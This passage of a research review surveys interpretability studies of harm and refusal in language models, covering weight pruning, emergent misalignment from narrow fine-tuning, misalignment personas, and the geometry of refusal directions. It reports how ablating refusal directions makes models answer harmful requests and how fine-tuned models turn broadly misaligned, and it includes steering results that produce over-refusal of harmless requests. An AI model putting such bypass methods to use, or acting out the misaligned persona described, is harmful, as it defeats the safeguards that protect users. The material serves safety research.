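| OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| OLMo 3, preference optimization | 98% | 83% |
| OLMo 3, reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 48% | |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 92% | 82% |
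| Mistral 7B, instruct | 66% | 12% |

After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, pruning mainly makes the model refuse more. Much of its apparently strong effect disappears once refusal is disabled. In the next stage, direct preference optimization, the model learns to favor the better of two answers. From then on, pruning impairs harmful answers even when the model cannot refuse. The contrast in pruning's effect is sharper when a loss of ten points on TriviaQA is allowed: 39% after supervised fine-tuning, 94% after preference optimization and 96% after reinforcement learning.

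Mistral fits this account because it had instruction training but no explicit safety training. The pretrained Qwen models already refuse a fair number of harmful requests, probably because their pretraining data contained examples of refusal. This would explain their reductions of about 93%, which otherwise look like exceptions. Results also varied with size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the researchers could not separate harmful answers from ordinary ability at 1.5 billion parameters, could do so with some loss of ability at 7 billion, and did best at 14 and 32 billion.

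The evidence does not establish that preference training creates a single mechanism for harm. OLMo's checkpoints differ in more than their preference training, and Orgad and colleagues say that only a controlled experiment could identify the cause. They also measured trivia accuracy before disabling refusal but measured harm afterwards, so the two edits together may do more general damage than the table suggests. Most importantly, the checkpoints show harmful answers separating from ordinary ability, but they don't show whether malware and hate come to share more weights during the same training.

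### Emergent misalignment

Harmful behavior can also spread from one subject to another without anyone asking for it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security holes and found that the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone could not explain it.

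Emergent misalignment would be a second case of sharing if different narrow datasets cause it through the same weights. Orgad and colleagues tested this with datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples from one dataset, had it answer 1,000 further prompts, and used the answers to score the weights of the original model. They then removed the highest-scoring weights from the original model and fine-tuned the pruned model. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the subject of the fine-tuning data.

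Pruning reduced emergent misalignment for all three datasets, and pruning weights identified with one dataset usually reduced it for another. The pruned models still learned the narrow behavior they were trained on. For example, a pruned model trained on bad medical advice gave medical advice about as bad as an unpruned model's, but its bad behavior spread less to other topics.

The researchers then removed the weights for harmful answers instead. This reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. The weights therefore seem to contain two shared mechanisms for harm rather than one. One supports harmful answers across categories such as malware and hate, and the other spreads misbehavior from a narrow dataset to unrelated questions.

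### The dispute over a common direction

Other researchers have looked for a shared cause of emergent misalignment in the residual stream. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used differences in means to extract a misalignment direction from models fine-tuned on different datasets. The cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8, which suggested that the models had converged on one representation.

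Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, suspected that the data's format was responsible. The medical, financial and sports datasets consist of requests for advice, while the insecure-code dataset consists of code to complete. They extracted directions from models trained on a wider range of data, and they rewrote some datasets in the other format while keeping the content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into functions that return that advice. They also used a dataset in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

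| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
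| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

In the Qwen rows, a harmless dataset about liking bad recorder music gives nearly the same direction as dangerous medical advice. The same medical advice written as code gives a direction much less like the original. Format mattered more than content in these comparisons.

Noise may account for some of the low figures. Changing the format of a dataset also cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average, and it is harder to extract a direction from a weakly misaligned model. But Li and colleagues' intervention results are hard to explain by noise alone. Their OLMo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing that model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction extracted from the insecure-code model raised it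 to 15.28%. If the two models shared a single direction, both removals should have lowered the rate. This result comes from one pair of datasets in one model, with no random direction for comparison, so it shows that transfer can fail badly but not how often it does.

Li and colleagues prefer to explain emergent misalignment by similarity to the training data, with harm spreading to prompts that resemble the training examples. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 ordinary chat prompts was from the average training prompt. More distant prompts tended to get less harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For the advice datasets, however, the closest prompts were also the most open-ended, which left more room for a harmful answer. The insecure-code dataset did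 not have this problem.

### A persona already in the model

Narrow training may also change the character the model plays. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a character in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model was given the same answer twice, after a prompt describing the speaker as either dangerously reckless or careful, so the difference in activations reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference in each of four domains, including code. Each set of directions spans a subspace, a small region of the full activation space.

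The subspaces from different domains overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Some overlap is expected, since every domain used the same contrast between recklessness and care. A contrast between writing styles overlapped even more across domains, at 0.80. But the reckless persona was mostly distinct from style, since the shared core of one overlapped with the shared core of the other by only 0.18.

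The interventions are more convincing. Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, and the rate of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to a model with no harmful fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while adding a random vector produced none.

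Removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow behavior that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, which Orgad and colleagues' pruning had left in place. Nadaf therefore cannot tell whether this removed misalignment specifically or the model's general ability to play a bad character. When Nadaf removed the subspace after fine-tuning instead, only 36% of the misalignment went away, so a trained model may have other ways to express it. Nadaf's results also all come from one model.

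Nadaf's subspace is compatible with the low cosines that Li and colleagues report. Two directions can lie in the same four-dimensional subspace and still be perpendicular, just as north and east lie on the same map. Insecure code and bad medical advice could therefore involve the same character traits in different combinations. Nadaf also found that three models with emergent misalignment had shifted in nearly the same direction (a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random comparisons). But all three had trained on advice, so Li and colleagues would also expect their shifts to be similar.

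The combinations do seem to differ. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six narrow datasets and asked each model whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI system. Models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports and bad medical advice chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they too gave harmful answers. When the insecure-code model had to pick out its own answer from a pair, it was right 97% of the time if its answer was harmless and 14% if it was harmful. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same division less sharply.

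Format cannot explain this division, because legal advice falls on the same side as insecure code. A preliminary analysis of the activations also complicates the idea of separate personas. Classifiers that detected harmful behavior in one of the six models worked well on the others, which suggests that the models share a representation of that behavior. Within each model, the direction for harmful behavior was nearly perpendicular to the direction for how the model described itself.

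## The case for many: harm directions that differ by category

In an appendix to their paper, Zhao and colleagues repeated their search for a harmfulness direction on one category of harm at a time. The results are the best evidence that models recognize different harms through different signals, even if they write harmful answers with shared weights.

### A direction for each category

For each category of questions in CatQA, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the chat template. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for the other categories. The refusal direction for the same category averaged 0.89 with the other refusal directions.

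The refusal figure is a useful control for sampling noise. CatQA has only 50 questions per category, and averages over so few prompts are noisy, which lowers the cosine between any two directions. But the harmfulness and refusal directions come from the same prompts, so if small samples were the main problem, the refusal directions should have diverged too. The control isn't perfect, because the harmfulness directions are taken at the last word of the request, which varies from prompt to prompt, while the refusal directions are taken at the end of the template, which is always the same marker. Wording can therefore affect the harmfulness directions more.

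Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the differences affect the model's behavior. They gave Qwen2 hateful requests in the reply-inversion test, where the model says whether a request could cause harm, and subtracted one direction at a time. The table shows the share of requests for which the model then answered "No", at the layer where each direction worked best.

| Direction subtracted | Hateful requests judged harmless |
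|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average of all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

The 52% is the most interesting result here. If there were one harm signal, each category direction would be that signal plus error from the particular prompts. Averaging would cancel much of the error, so the average direction should work at least as well as the hate direction. The average direction worked only about half as well, which suggests that Qwen2 classifies hateful requests as harmful partly using a signal that averaging weakens.

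There is a duller explanation, which is that the average direction was a weaker push. Suppose each of the 11 category directions has length 1 and every pair has a cosine of 0.6. Their average then has length

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 10 \times 0.6}{11}} \approx 0.80$$

and only 0.64 of that lies along the hate direction. Subtracting the average would move a hateful request 64% as far along the hate direction as subtracting the hate direction itself. Zhao and colleagues' steering formula adds each direction at its natural length, so a difference of this kind could account for some of the gap. The political campaigning direction may be short too, since many questions in that category are mild.

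Residual length is unlikely to fully explain why some categories affect harm judgments more than others. When Park and colleagues scaled their category residuals to a common length, hate and adult content still had the largest effects in all three of their models.

The adult-content result is evidence against every category having its own signal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Qwen2 represents hate and adult content similarly, which would mean it has fewer harm signals than CatQA has categories. But they report this test only for hateful requests. If the adult-content direction also made Qwen2 classify malware and fraud requests as harmless, it would look more like a strong general harm direction than one shared by just hate and adult content.

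### How far apart is 0.6?

Two directions with a cosine of 0.6 are far from independent. By comparison, Llorente-Saguer found that across 12 models, a fitted harm direction lies 88.1 degrees from random directions on average, a cosine of about 0.03.

Random directions are a weak baseline, though. Llorente-Saguer also compared the line along which harmless prompts vary most with the line along which harmful prompts vary most. These lines were 65 degrees apart on average, a cosine of about 0.43, although neither was chosen to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Some alignment between harm directions may therefore come from the general shape of the model's activations.

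A cosine of 0.6 also leaves room for category-specific signals. The simplest arrangement that gives every pair of unit-length category directions a cosine of 0.6 is

$$v_c = \sqrt{0.6}\,g + \sqrt{0.4}\,u_c$$

where $g$ is a direction common to all categories and $u_c$ is one that belongs to category $c$ alone, with all of these directions perpendicular to one another. The common part makes up 60% of each direction's squared length and the category's own part 40%, which later layers could rely on heavily.

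Two directions for the same kind of harm can have a cosine below 0.6. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* reports cosines of 0.76 to 0.92 between self-harm directions from adjacent layers, but only 0.14 to 0.38 between those from the first and last thirds of a network. It would be odd to conclude that the model has two concepts of self-harm, so we can't infer how many concepts a model has from a cosine of 0.6. We also can't use it to predict whether an intervention will transfer, as the two-number model showed, so the steering results deserve more weight than the cosines.

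### How the directions form in training

If harm categories are separate concepts, a model might learn them at different points in training. Maruyama and Pace, in an exploratory report on the forum LessWrong, looked for this in 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from its random starting state to the finished chat model. They extracted one direction for each of seven BeaverTails categories, using 1,000 harmful prompts per category, and a general harm direction from all seven together. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, and every measurement used layer 15.

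Each category's cosine with general harm changed sharply in roughly the first 1,000 training steps, then stayed fairly flat for the rest of pretraining. Violence and non-violent crime remained close to general harm, and discrimination was at an intermediate distance. Privacy violation was the clearest outlier, though hate speech was also some distance away. When Maruyama and Pace compared the categories with each other, drugs, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence formed a fairly tight cluster. The seven directions did not merge at any checkpoint.

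They did move together. Directions from nearby checkpoints were similar, but the similarity fell between stages of training, with the largest shift at supervised fine-tuning. The pattern was nearly identical for all seven categories. This looks like a point in favor of a single harm concept until one considers the harmless prompts, whose average activation shifted at the same moments. Training seems to rearrange the whole space, carrying everything in it along. A rotation $R$, for example, changes every direction but preserves the angles between them:

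$$\cos(Ra, Rb) = \cos(a, b)$$

A rotation would explain how the directions could change so much while their relations to one another changed so little. Maruyama and Pace leave open whether the shift is a rotation.

A more serious problem for the many-signals view is that some of the layout was already present in the randomly initialized model, before any training. An untrained model cannot have separate concepts of privacy and violence, so the differences must come from the prompts themselves, such as their vocabulary. Directions from the untrained model also separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC near 1.

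Maruyama and Pace tried to remove these cues by having a language model paraphrase the test prompts. The AUROC at early checkpoints then fell to about 0.6 to 0.8 for some categories but stayed near 1 for violence and privacy. On other test sets, which replaced the harmful content of a request but kept its structure, the untrained model scored close to chance and later checkpoints did better, so the trained directions seem to capture some meaning. But privacy is both the clearest outlier among the categories and one of the two whose surface cues were hardest to remove. Some of its distance from the other categories may therefore have little to do with harm, and a fixed set of Alpaca prompts cannot cancel that part.

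The directions took longer to become useful for steering. Maruyama and Pace added directions from six checkpoints to the finished chat model, which refused about 31% of a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts without steering. The earliest directions made its output incoherent, and scaling them down did not give reliable control. Directions from about step 100,000 onward changed the refusal rate modestly but predictably, and those from after fine-tuning had a much stronger effect. Adding a direction could make the model refuse nearly everything, but subtracting one lowered refusals only slightly. Maruyama and Pace measured the overall refusal rate, so their results cannot show whether the privacy direction, for example, affects the model differently from the violence direction.

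Supervised fine-tuning also brought hate speech and privacy somewhat closer to general harm. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that OLMo 3 7B's rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning for the chat version. Learning to decline all kinds of harmful requests in much the same way may move these categories closer to general harm. The timing fits, but nobody has tested whether one change causes the other.

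### Do more capable models separate harms more finely?

Zhao and colleagues found differences between category directions in all three of their models, but the directions were closer together in Llama 2 than in the newer Llama 3 and Qwen2. They suggest that more capable models may develop a finer-grained understanding of harm. Three models can't establish this, especially since they differ in training data and safety training as well as capability. All three also have only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

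OLMo is a better comparison because it is one model becoming more capable over time. It has learned almost nothing by step 1,000 and is a competent language model by the end of pretraining, yet the distances between its harm categories and general harm hardly change between those points. Fine-tuning then moves two of the outliers closer to general harm. The capability explanation would predict neither result.

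Model size doesn't seem to make much difference either, though there is little evidence. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compared the direction for refusing harmful requests with the direction for refusing self-referential ones. Their cosine similarity was 0.28 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.25 in Gemma 2 9B. The test is indirect because it compares categories of refusal, not of harm.

Zhao and colleagues also use the spacing of the categories to explain why their detector caught more of the harmful texts in the OpenAI moderation dataset with Llama 2 than with the other models. They reason that if the categories lie close together, an unfamiliar harm should land near a familiar one. A simpler explanation is that the Llama 2 detector flags too much, since it also raised many false alarms on ToxicChat.

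Their attempt to repair the weaker detectors is more informative. They added a small number of examples, such as 50 sexual texts for the test on sexual content, to the harmful prompts that define the detector. Qwen2's detection rates rose from 20–51% to 83–95%, depending on the category. This would be expected if each harm had its own signal and the original prompts had left most of them out. However, the added examples also gave the detector information about what texts in the moderation dataset look like, which could explain the improvement too. Adding 50 hateful texts and testing on sexual ones would have distinguished the two explanations. The reported results also cover only harmful texts, so they don't show how many more safe texts the repaired detectors flag.

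### Many features, one refusal

Sparse autoencoders give another view of the same question, because they can show which features lead a model to refuse. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, worked backward from the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B. They measured the model's activation along that direction, $r$, at layer 15, and asked how much it would change if a feature at layer 5 became slightly stronger:

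$$\text{score}_i = \sum_t d_i \cdot \frac{\partial\,(r \cdot h^{15}_{\text{last}})}{\partial h^{5}_t}$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the sum runs over the tokens of the prompt. A high score suggests that the feature contributes to refusal. To test this, the researchers added high-scoring features to the prompt's activations and checked whether the model refused.

The experiment used three innocent prompts that Gemma normally answers. For a prompt about hugging someone, the top feature concerned sexual content. For one about testing the effect of a new bacterium, the high-scoring features included one for infectious disease. For one about getting a client to pay, they included features for scams and for words such as "dangerous". Adding the sexual-content, disease or scam feature made the model refuse, and its stated reasons matched the feature. With the scam feature, for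 instance, Gemma declined to explain how to scam people, although the prompt had not requested that.

The stated reasons are weak evidence because, as a commenter on the post pointed out, a model may begin to refuse and only then come up with a justification. The gradients and the refusals themselves are better evidence. However, the researchers used only three prompts, all written to sit near the border of refusal, and they chose layer 5 arbitrarily.

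Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) worked on a larger scale in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven CatQA categories, they identified the 20 features that mattered most to refusal. Seven of the 20 were shared by every category in Gemma, and ten in Llama. Suppressing the shared features weakened refusal much more than suppressing the rest, even when the rest came from the category being tested.

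The researchers concluded that the common features represent refusal and that the others represent particular harms, such as violence or drugs. When they suppressed the harm features, activity in the refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random sets of 100 times as many features reduced it by only 5% and 19%. So the harm features seem to act upstream of refusal, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal directions are more alike than harmfulness directions. *REINS* (2026), a recent defense, uses the same arrangement. It selects which harm features to suppress separately for each prompt, but strengthens one fixed set of refusal features.

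Yeo and colleagues assigned every feature common to all seven categories to refusal. A feature for harm in general would also be common to all seven, so their method would have labeled it as refusal too. They also searched only among features that pointed close to the refusal direction. Their results are good evidence that specific harm features exist and influence refusal, but they could not have revealed a general harm signal between those features and refusal.

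Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found evidence that fine-tuning builds a general-purpose "harmful requests" feature out of features for specific harms learned in pretraining. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a similar route for a prompt in which the model must assemble the word "bomb" from its letters. The word activates features for bombs and weapons, these activate features for harmful requests and refusals, and those promote the "I" that opens the refusal. In these examples, the model represents specific dangers separately and also combines them before it refuses.

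## Whether refusal has one dimension or several

Researchers disagree about how many dimensions refusal has, and the number may have little to do with kinds of harm. Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction, which looked like evidence for a single harm signal. By the same reasoning, refusal with several dimensions would suggest several harm signals.

### Cones of refusal directions

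Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. Their search starts with a random vector and repeatedly adjusts it toward three goals. Adding the vector should make the model refuse harmless requests, removing it should make the model answer harmful ones, and removing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. The resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, with fewer side effects. For example, they lost 40% less accuracy on average on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

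The researchers then searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They call such a region a cone:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

Here $b_1$ to $b_N$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, the axes of the cone. The cone excludes negative values of $\lambda_i$, which a subspace would allow, because reversing a refusal direction lowers refusal. In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of the plane between the two axes, and in five dimensions it is 1/32 of the subspace. The search scores random directions inside the cone as well as the axes, so a cone does not pass if only its axes work.

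Wollschläger and colleagues report cones of up to five dimensions in seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They tested 256 directions from each cone and found that more of them failed to suppress refusal as the number of dimensions grew. In Gemma 2 2B, the results worsened sharply at the fifth dimension, so four is a fairer count for that model. Results also worsened faster in smaller Qwen2.5 models than in larger ones. The researchers suggest that a wider residual stream (5,120 numbers in the 14B model, 1,536 in the 1.5B model) has room for more perpendicular directions that work.

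Different directions in a cone also worked on different prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, trying a few directions on each prompt and keeping the best result suppressed refusal more often than randomly sampling the same number of answers with one direction and keeping the best. The advantage disappeared with many attempts, as random variation mattered more.

### Perpendicular directions can still interact

The perpendicular axes of a cone are not necessarily separate mechanisms, because later layers can link them. Within one layer, removing one of two perpendicular directions leaves the other unchanged. But suppose the residual stream holds $(4, 2)$ and the next layer adds half of the first number to the second, giving $(4, 4)$. If a researcher sets only the first number to zero beforehand, the stream holds $(0, 2)$ and the next layer adds nothing, so the second number ends up at 2 instead of 4.

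Wollschläger and colleagues saw this in real models. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $l$,

$$\cos(x^{l}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{l}_{-\mu}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{l}, \mu) = \cos(x^{l}_{-\lambda}, \mu)$$

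where $x^{l}_{-\mu}$ is the activation after removing $\mu$ at that layer and all earlier ones. In other words, removing one direction does not change how strongly the model expresses the other.

The researchers found several directions that nearly meet this standard and affect refusal more than random vectors do, though later ones had less effect. Removing several of them together had a cumulative effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more suppressed refusal better than removing the difference in means did. Combining differences in means from several layers brought no such gain. The researchers also found text that lowers the expression of at least one of these directions when added to a prompt.

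This is good evidence that the difference in means misses part of refusal, but weaker evidence for distinct mechanisms. The researchers trained every direction on the same target answers, which they had generated with the difference in means, and they acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a request is too vague to answer or asks a text model to transcribe an audio file. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of prompts that models should decline or often decline by mistake. Six involve harm or company policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four contain requests that are incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the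 model's abilities or addressed to it as if it were human. The last contains harmless requests that sound dangerous.

For each set, the researchers computed a direction as the difference in mean activations between prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered, measured just before the reply begins. In Gemma 2 9B, most of the 11 directions were clearly different from one another. For example, the directions for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that sound dangerous had a cosine similarity of −0.06. Sampling noise cannot explain this, because directions computed from separate samples of the same kind of prompt had cosine similarities of 0.96 to 0.99.

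The refusal directions fell into two groups, one for harm and policy and one for requests that the model cannot properly answer. Directions within the first group were often close, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes, and 0.80 between crimes and professional advice. Much of the variety in refusal therefore comes from refusals unrelated to harm. The source of the prompts also mattered. The direction for general safety refusals, from WildGuardMix, had a cosine similarity of only 0.70 with hate speech and 0.73 with crimes, both from SORRY-Bench.

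Joad and colleagues then added each direction to Gemma at several strengths. Each cell below gives the share of harmful requests that Gemma refused, followed by the share of harmless ones.

| Direction added | Cosine with the crime direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 1.00 | 95% / 22% | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% |
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 94% / 22% | 98% / 65% | 100% / 100% |
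| Unqualified advice | 0.80 | 94% / 29% | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.48 | 89% / 22% | 91% / 38% | 95% / 69% |
| Treating the model as human | 0.41 | 95% / 24% | 95% / 38% | 100% / 66% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.40 | 94% / 20% | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% |

Steering along any of the directions raises refusal of harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The researchers conclude that steering works like one control knob, whichever direction they use. The directions for unanswerable requests have a weaker effect at a given strength, but at higher strengths they reach much the same balance between the two kinds of refusal. For example, the direction for requests that treat the model as human gives nearly the same result at strength 60 as the direction for requests for help with crimes does at strength 30.

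The evidence for a nearly identical trade-off is weaker than it looks. The researchers' main comparison uses strength 100, at which Gemma refuses almost everything, and any two directions that make a model refuse everything will look the same. Even at lower strengths, Gemma refuses about 90% or more of the harmful requests, which leaves little room for the directions to differ on those requests.

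The directions differ more in the reason the model gives for refusing. With the direction for treating the model as human, all of Gemma's sampled replies cited its limitations as a machine, even when the request was harmful. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% claimed not to understand. The difference was less clear in other models. In Llama 3 and Qwen, the direction for treating the model as human mostly produced ordinary safety refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a similar pattern with two kinds of refusal. Adding either direction generally raised refusal, but one led the model to cite a lack of knowledge and the other led it to cite safety.

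Features found with sparse autoencoders may explain the common effect. Joad and colleagues ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered ones. They found a core shared by all 11 kinds of refusal, plus many features specific to a few kinds. Averaging the directions of ten top features reproduced the common effect in Gemma and Llama, while random features had much weaker effects. Different refusal directions may therefore be different mixtures of largely the same features.

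The size of the core is uncertain. For each kind of refusal, the researchers listed the top 1,000 of 16,384 features, and they reported that 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists. That cannot be right, because some pairs of lists share only 731 features, and the number common to all 11 cannot be higher than that. Pairs still overlap a great deal (by up to 977 features), but a list of 1,000 probably includes many features that have little to do with refusal. A shared feature may also mean different things in different data. A language model labeled one as requests for harmful public messages in the combined data, but as requests for unsupported media in the data on the model's limitations.

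### Several inputs to one decision

The cones are compatible with the single knob. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two numbers exceeds 4. Harmless requests produce $(0, 0)$ and harmful ones $(3, 3)$. Adding 5 to either number makes the model refuse a harmless request. So does adding a vector of length 5 in any direction between the two axes, because the sum is then at least 5. Setting either number to 0 in a harmful request leaves a sum of 3, so the model answers. Every direction between the axes passes both tests, so this model has a two-dimensional refusal cone even though its decision depends only on the sum.

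Each axis is enough to cause refusal, but neither accounts for all of it. Different requests can also depend on different axes, which would explain why different directions in a cone worked on different prompts. For example, a request at $(5, 1)$ depends mostly on the first axis and one at $(1, 5)$ mostly on the second.

The example also helps explain why large cones are better at causing refusal than at suppressing it. If the direction that determines refusal is an equal mix of $N$ perpendicular directions, adding a vector of length 1 along one of them raises the refusal score by $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.45 when $N$ is 5. Removing that component from a request that lies along the refusal direction lowers its score by only $1/N$, or 20%. In the Qwen2.5 models, Wollschläger and colleagues found that most directions in cones too large to suppress refusal reliably still caused it.

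Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) calls a behavior $t$-dimensionally steerable if $t$ is the smallest number of dimensions needed to cause and suppress it reliably. By this standard, refusal triggered by safety training is one-dimensional in safety-related settings, although more general refusals have a different geometry. Researchers searching for cones instead look for the largest number of dimensions in which every direction works. In the model with two numbers, they would count two dimensions, while the steering definition gives one.

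For some practical purposes, treating refusal as one dimension also works better than treating it as several. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) tried to make steering for other behaviors safer by removing the part of each steering vector that affects refusal. Removing one dimension worked best. Removing four or eight weakened the intended behavior more without making the model meaningfully safer.

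The idea that a single direction controls refusal is more convincing for adding refusal than for removing it. When Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction from Gemma, the model refused no more than 15% of the harm and policy requests it had previously refused, but it still refused 34% to 45% of the requests it had declined as unclear or beyond its abilities. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* likewise found one direction for refusing harmful requests and another for refusing questions about the model itself, and removing either one selectively reduced that kind of refusal. Harm and inability appear to be separate inputs to refusal, so the model can still refuse because of one after the other is removed.

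Joad and colleagues also report that a direction from a mix of prompts covering all 11 kinds suppressed 70% to 87% of refusals, while directions from single kinds usually did much worse. They take this as a sign of a shared core. But in their appendix, directions from random mixtures drawn evenly from the 11 kinds suppressed only 35% to 46% on average, and in Qwen, a direction from WildGuardMix alone matched the 87% result. In Gemma, two directions both from WildGuardMix suppressed 76% and 2% of refusals. The choice of examples can therefore matter as much as whether they cover every kind of refusal.

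### Models that one direction does not control

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found models where one direction is not enough to capture refusal, even for harmful requests. Winninger's method trains a classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. It takes seconds, while searching for cones takes hours, so it is practical for models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

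Removing the difference in means led the two smallest Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to answer 80% and 51% of harmful requests. The 8B and 14B models answered only 7% and 6%. The 8B model answered 20% with one of Winninger's directions removed, 62% with three removed, and 73% with five removed. Removing up to ten random directions had no effect on refusal in the 8B and 14B models, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the increase.

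A model that refuses when *either* of two numbers is high could produce this result. For a request at $(6, 0)$, removing the diagonal direction, which is the direction of the sum, leaves $(3, -3)$, and the first number might still be high enough to trigger refusal. A model that refuses based on the sum cannot produce this result, because removing that direction would always end refusal.

Another possibility is timing. Winninger measured activations at the last token of the prompt, but Qwen3 reasons at length before it refuses, and other researchers have found that such models may trigger refusal only near the end of that reasoning. A direction taken from the prompt may therefore miss part of the decision to refuse, even if that decision has one dimension.

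The extra directions do not form a cone either. Only the first direction reliably made the 8B model refuse harmless requests. The second sometimes did, but soon made the output incoherent, and the third to fifth had almost no effect. Winninger cannot tell whether this reflects the true shape of refusal or a mistake in the implementation, and leaves open what the subspace represents.

Winninger suggests that larger models represent refusal in more dimensions, but the evidence comes from only four sizes of Qwen3. The 14B model still refused about 81% of harmful requests after five directions were removed. It may have more refusal dimensions, or the method may have failed to find the right ones.

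### What the shape of refusal implies about kinds of harm

The axes of the five-dimensional cone that Wollschläger and colleagues found probably do not correspond to separate kinds of harm, such as malware or hate. They scored every axis on harmful prompts from a broad mixture of sources, so an axis that controlled refusal of malware alone would have scored poorly on the rest. The search also started from a random point, and nothing in it tied the axes to categories. Because the researchers report success rates pooled over harms, some axes may still affect one kind more than another, but the number of dimensions can't show whether they do.

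The number of dimensions may depend on how the model learned to word its refusals. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) provides evidence that refusal is nearly one-dimensional when the refusals in the training data begin similarly, and that more varied openings can add dimensions. If so, a developer could change how many dimensions refusal has without changing which harms the model recognizes.

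Winninger comes closer to testing kinds of harm in one comparison, which groups harmful prompts by topic, computes a difference in means for each group and removes the directions that are least alike. Qwen3 8B answered 2% of harmful requests after one topic direction was removed, 22% after three and 37% after five. We would expect this increase if different topics led to refusal by partly separate routes. However, removing Winninger's own directions, which use no topic labels, led the same model to answer far more harmful requests, so topics may not be the most natural way to divide up refusal. A breakdown of the newly answered requests by topic would be more informative than the totals.

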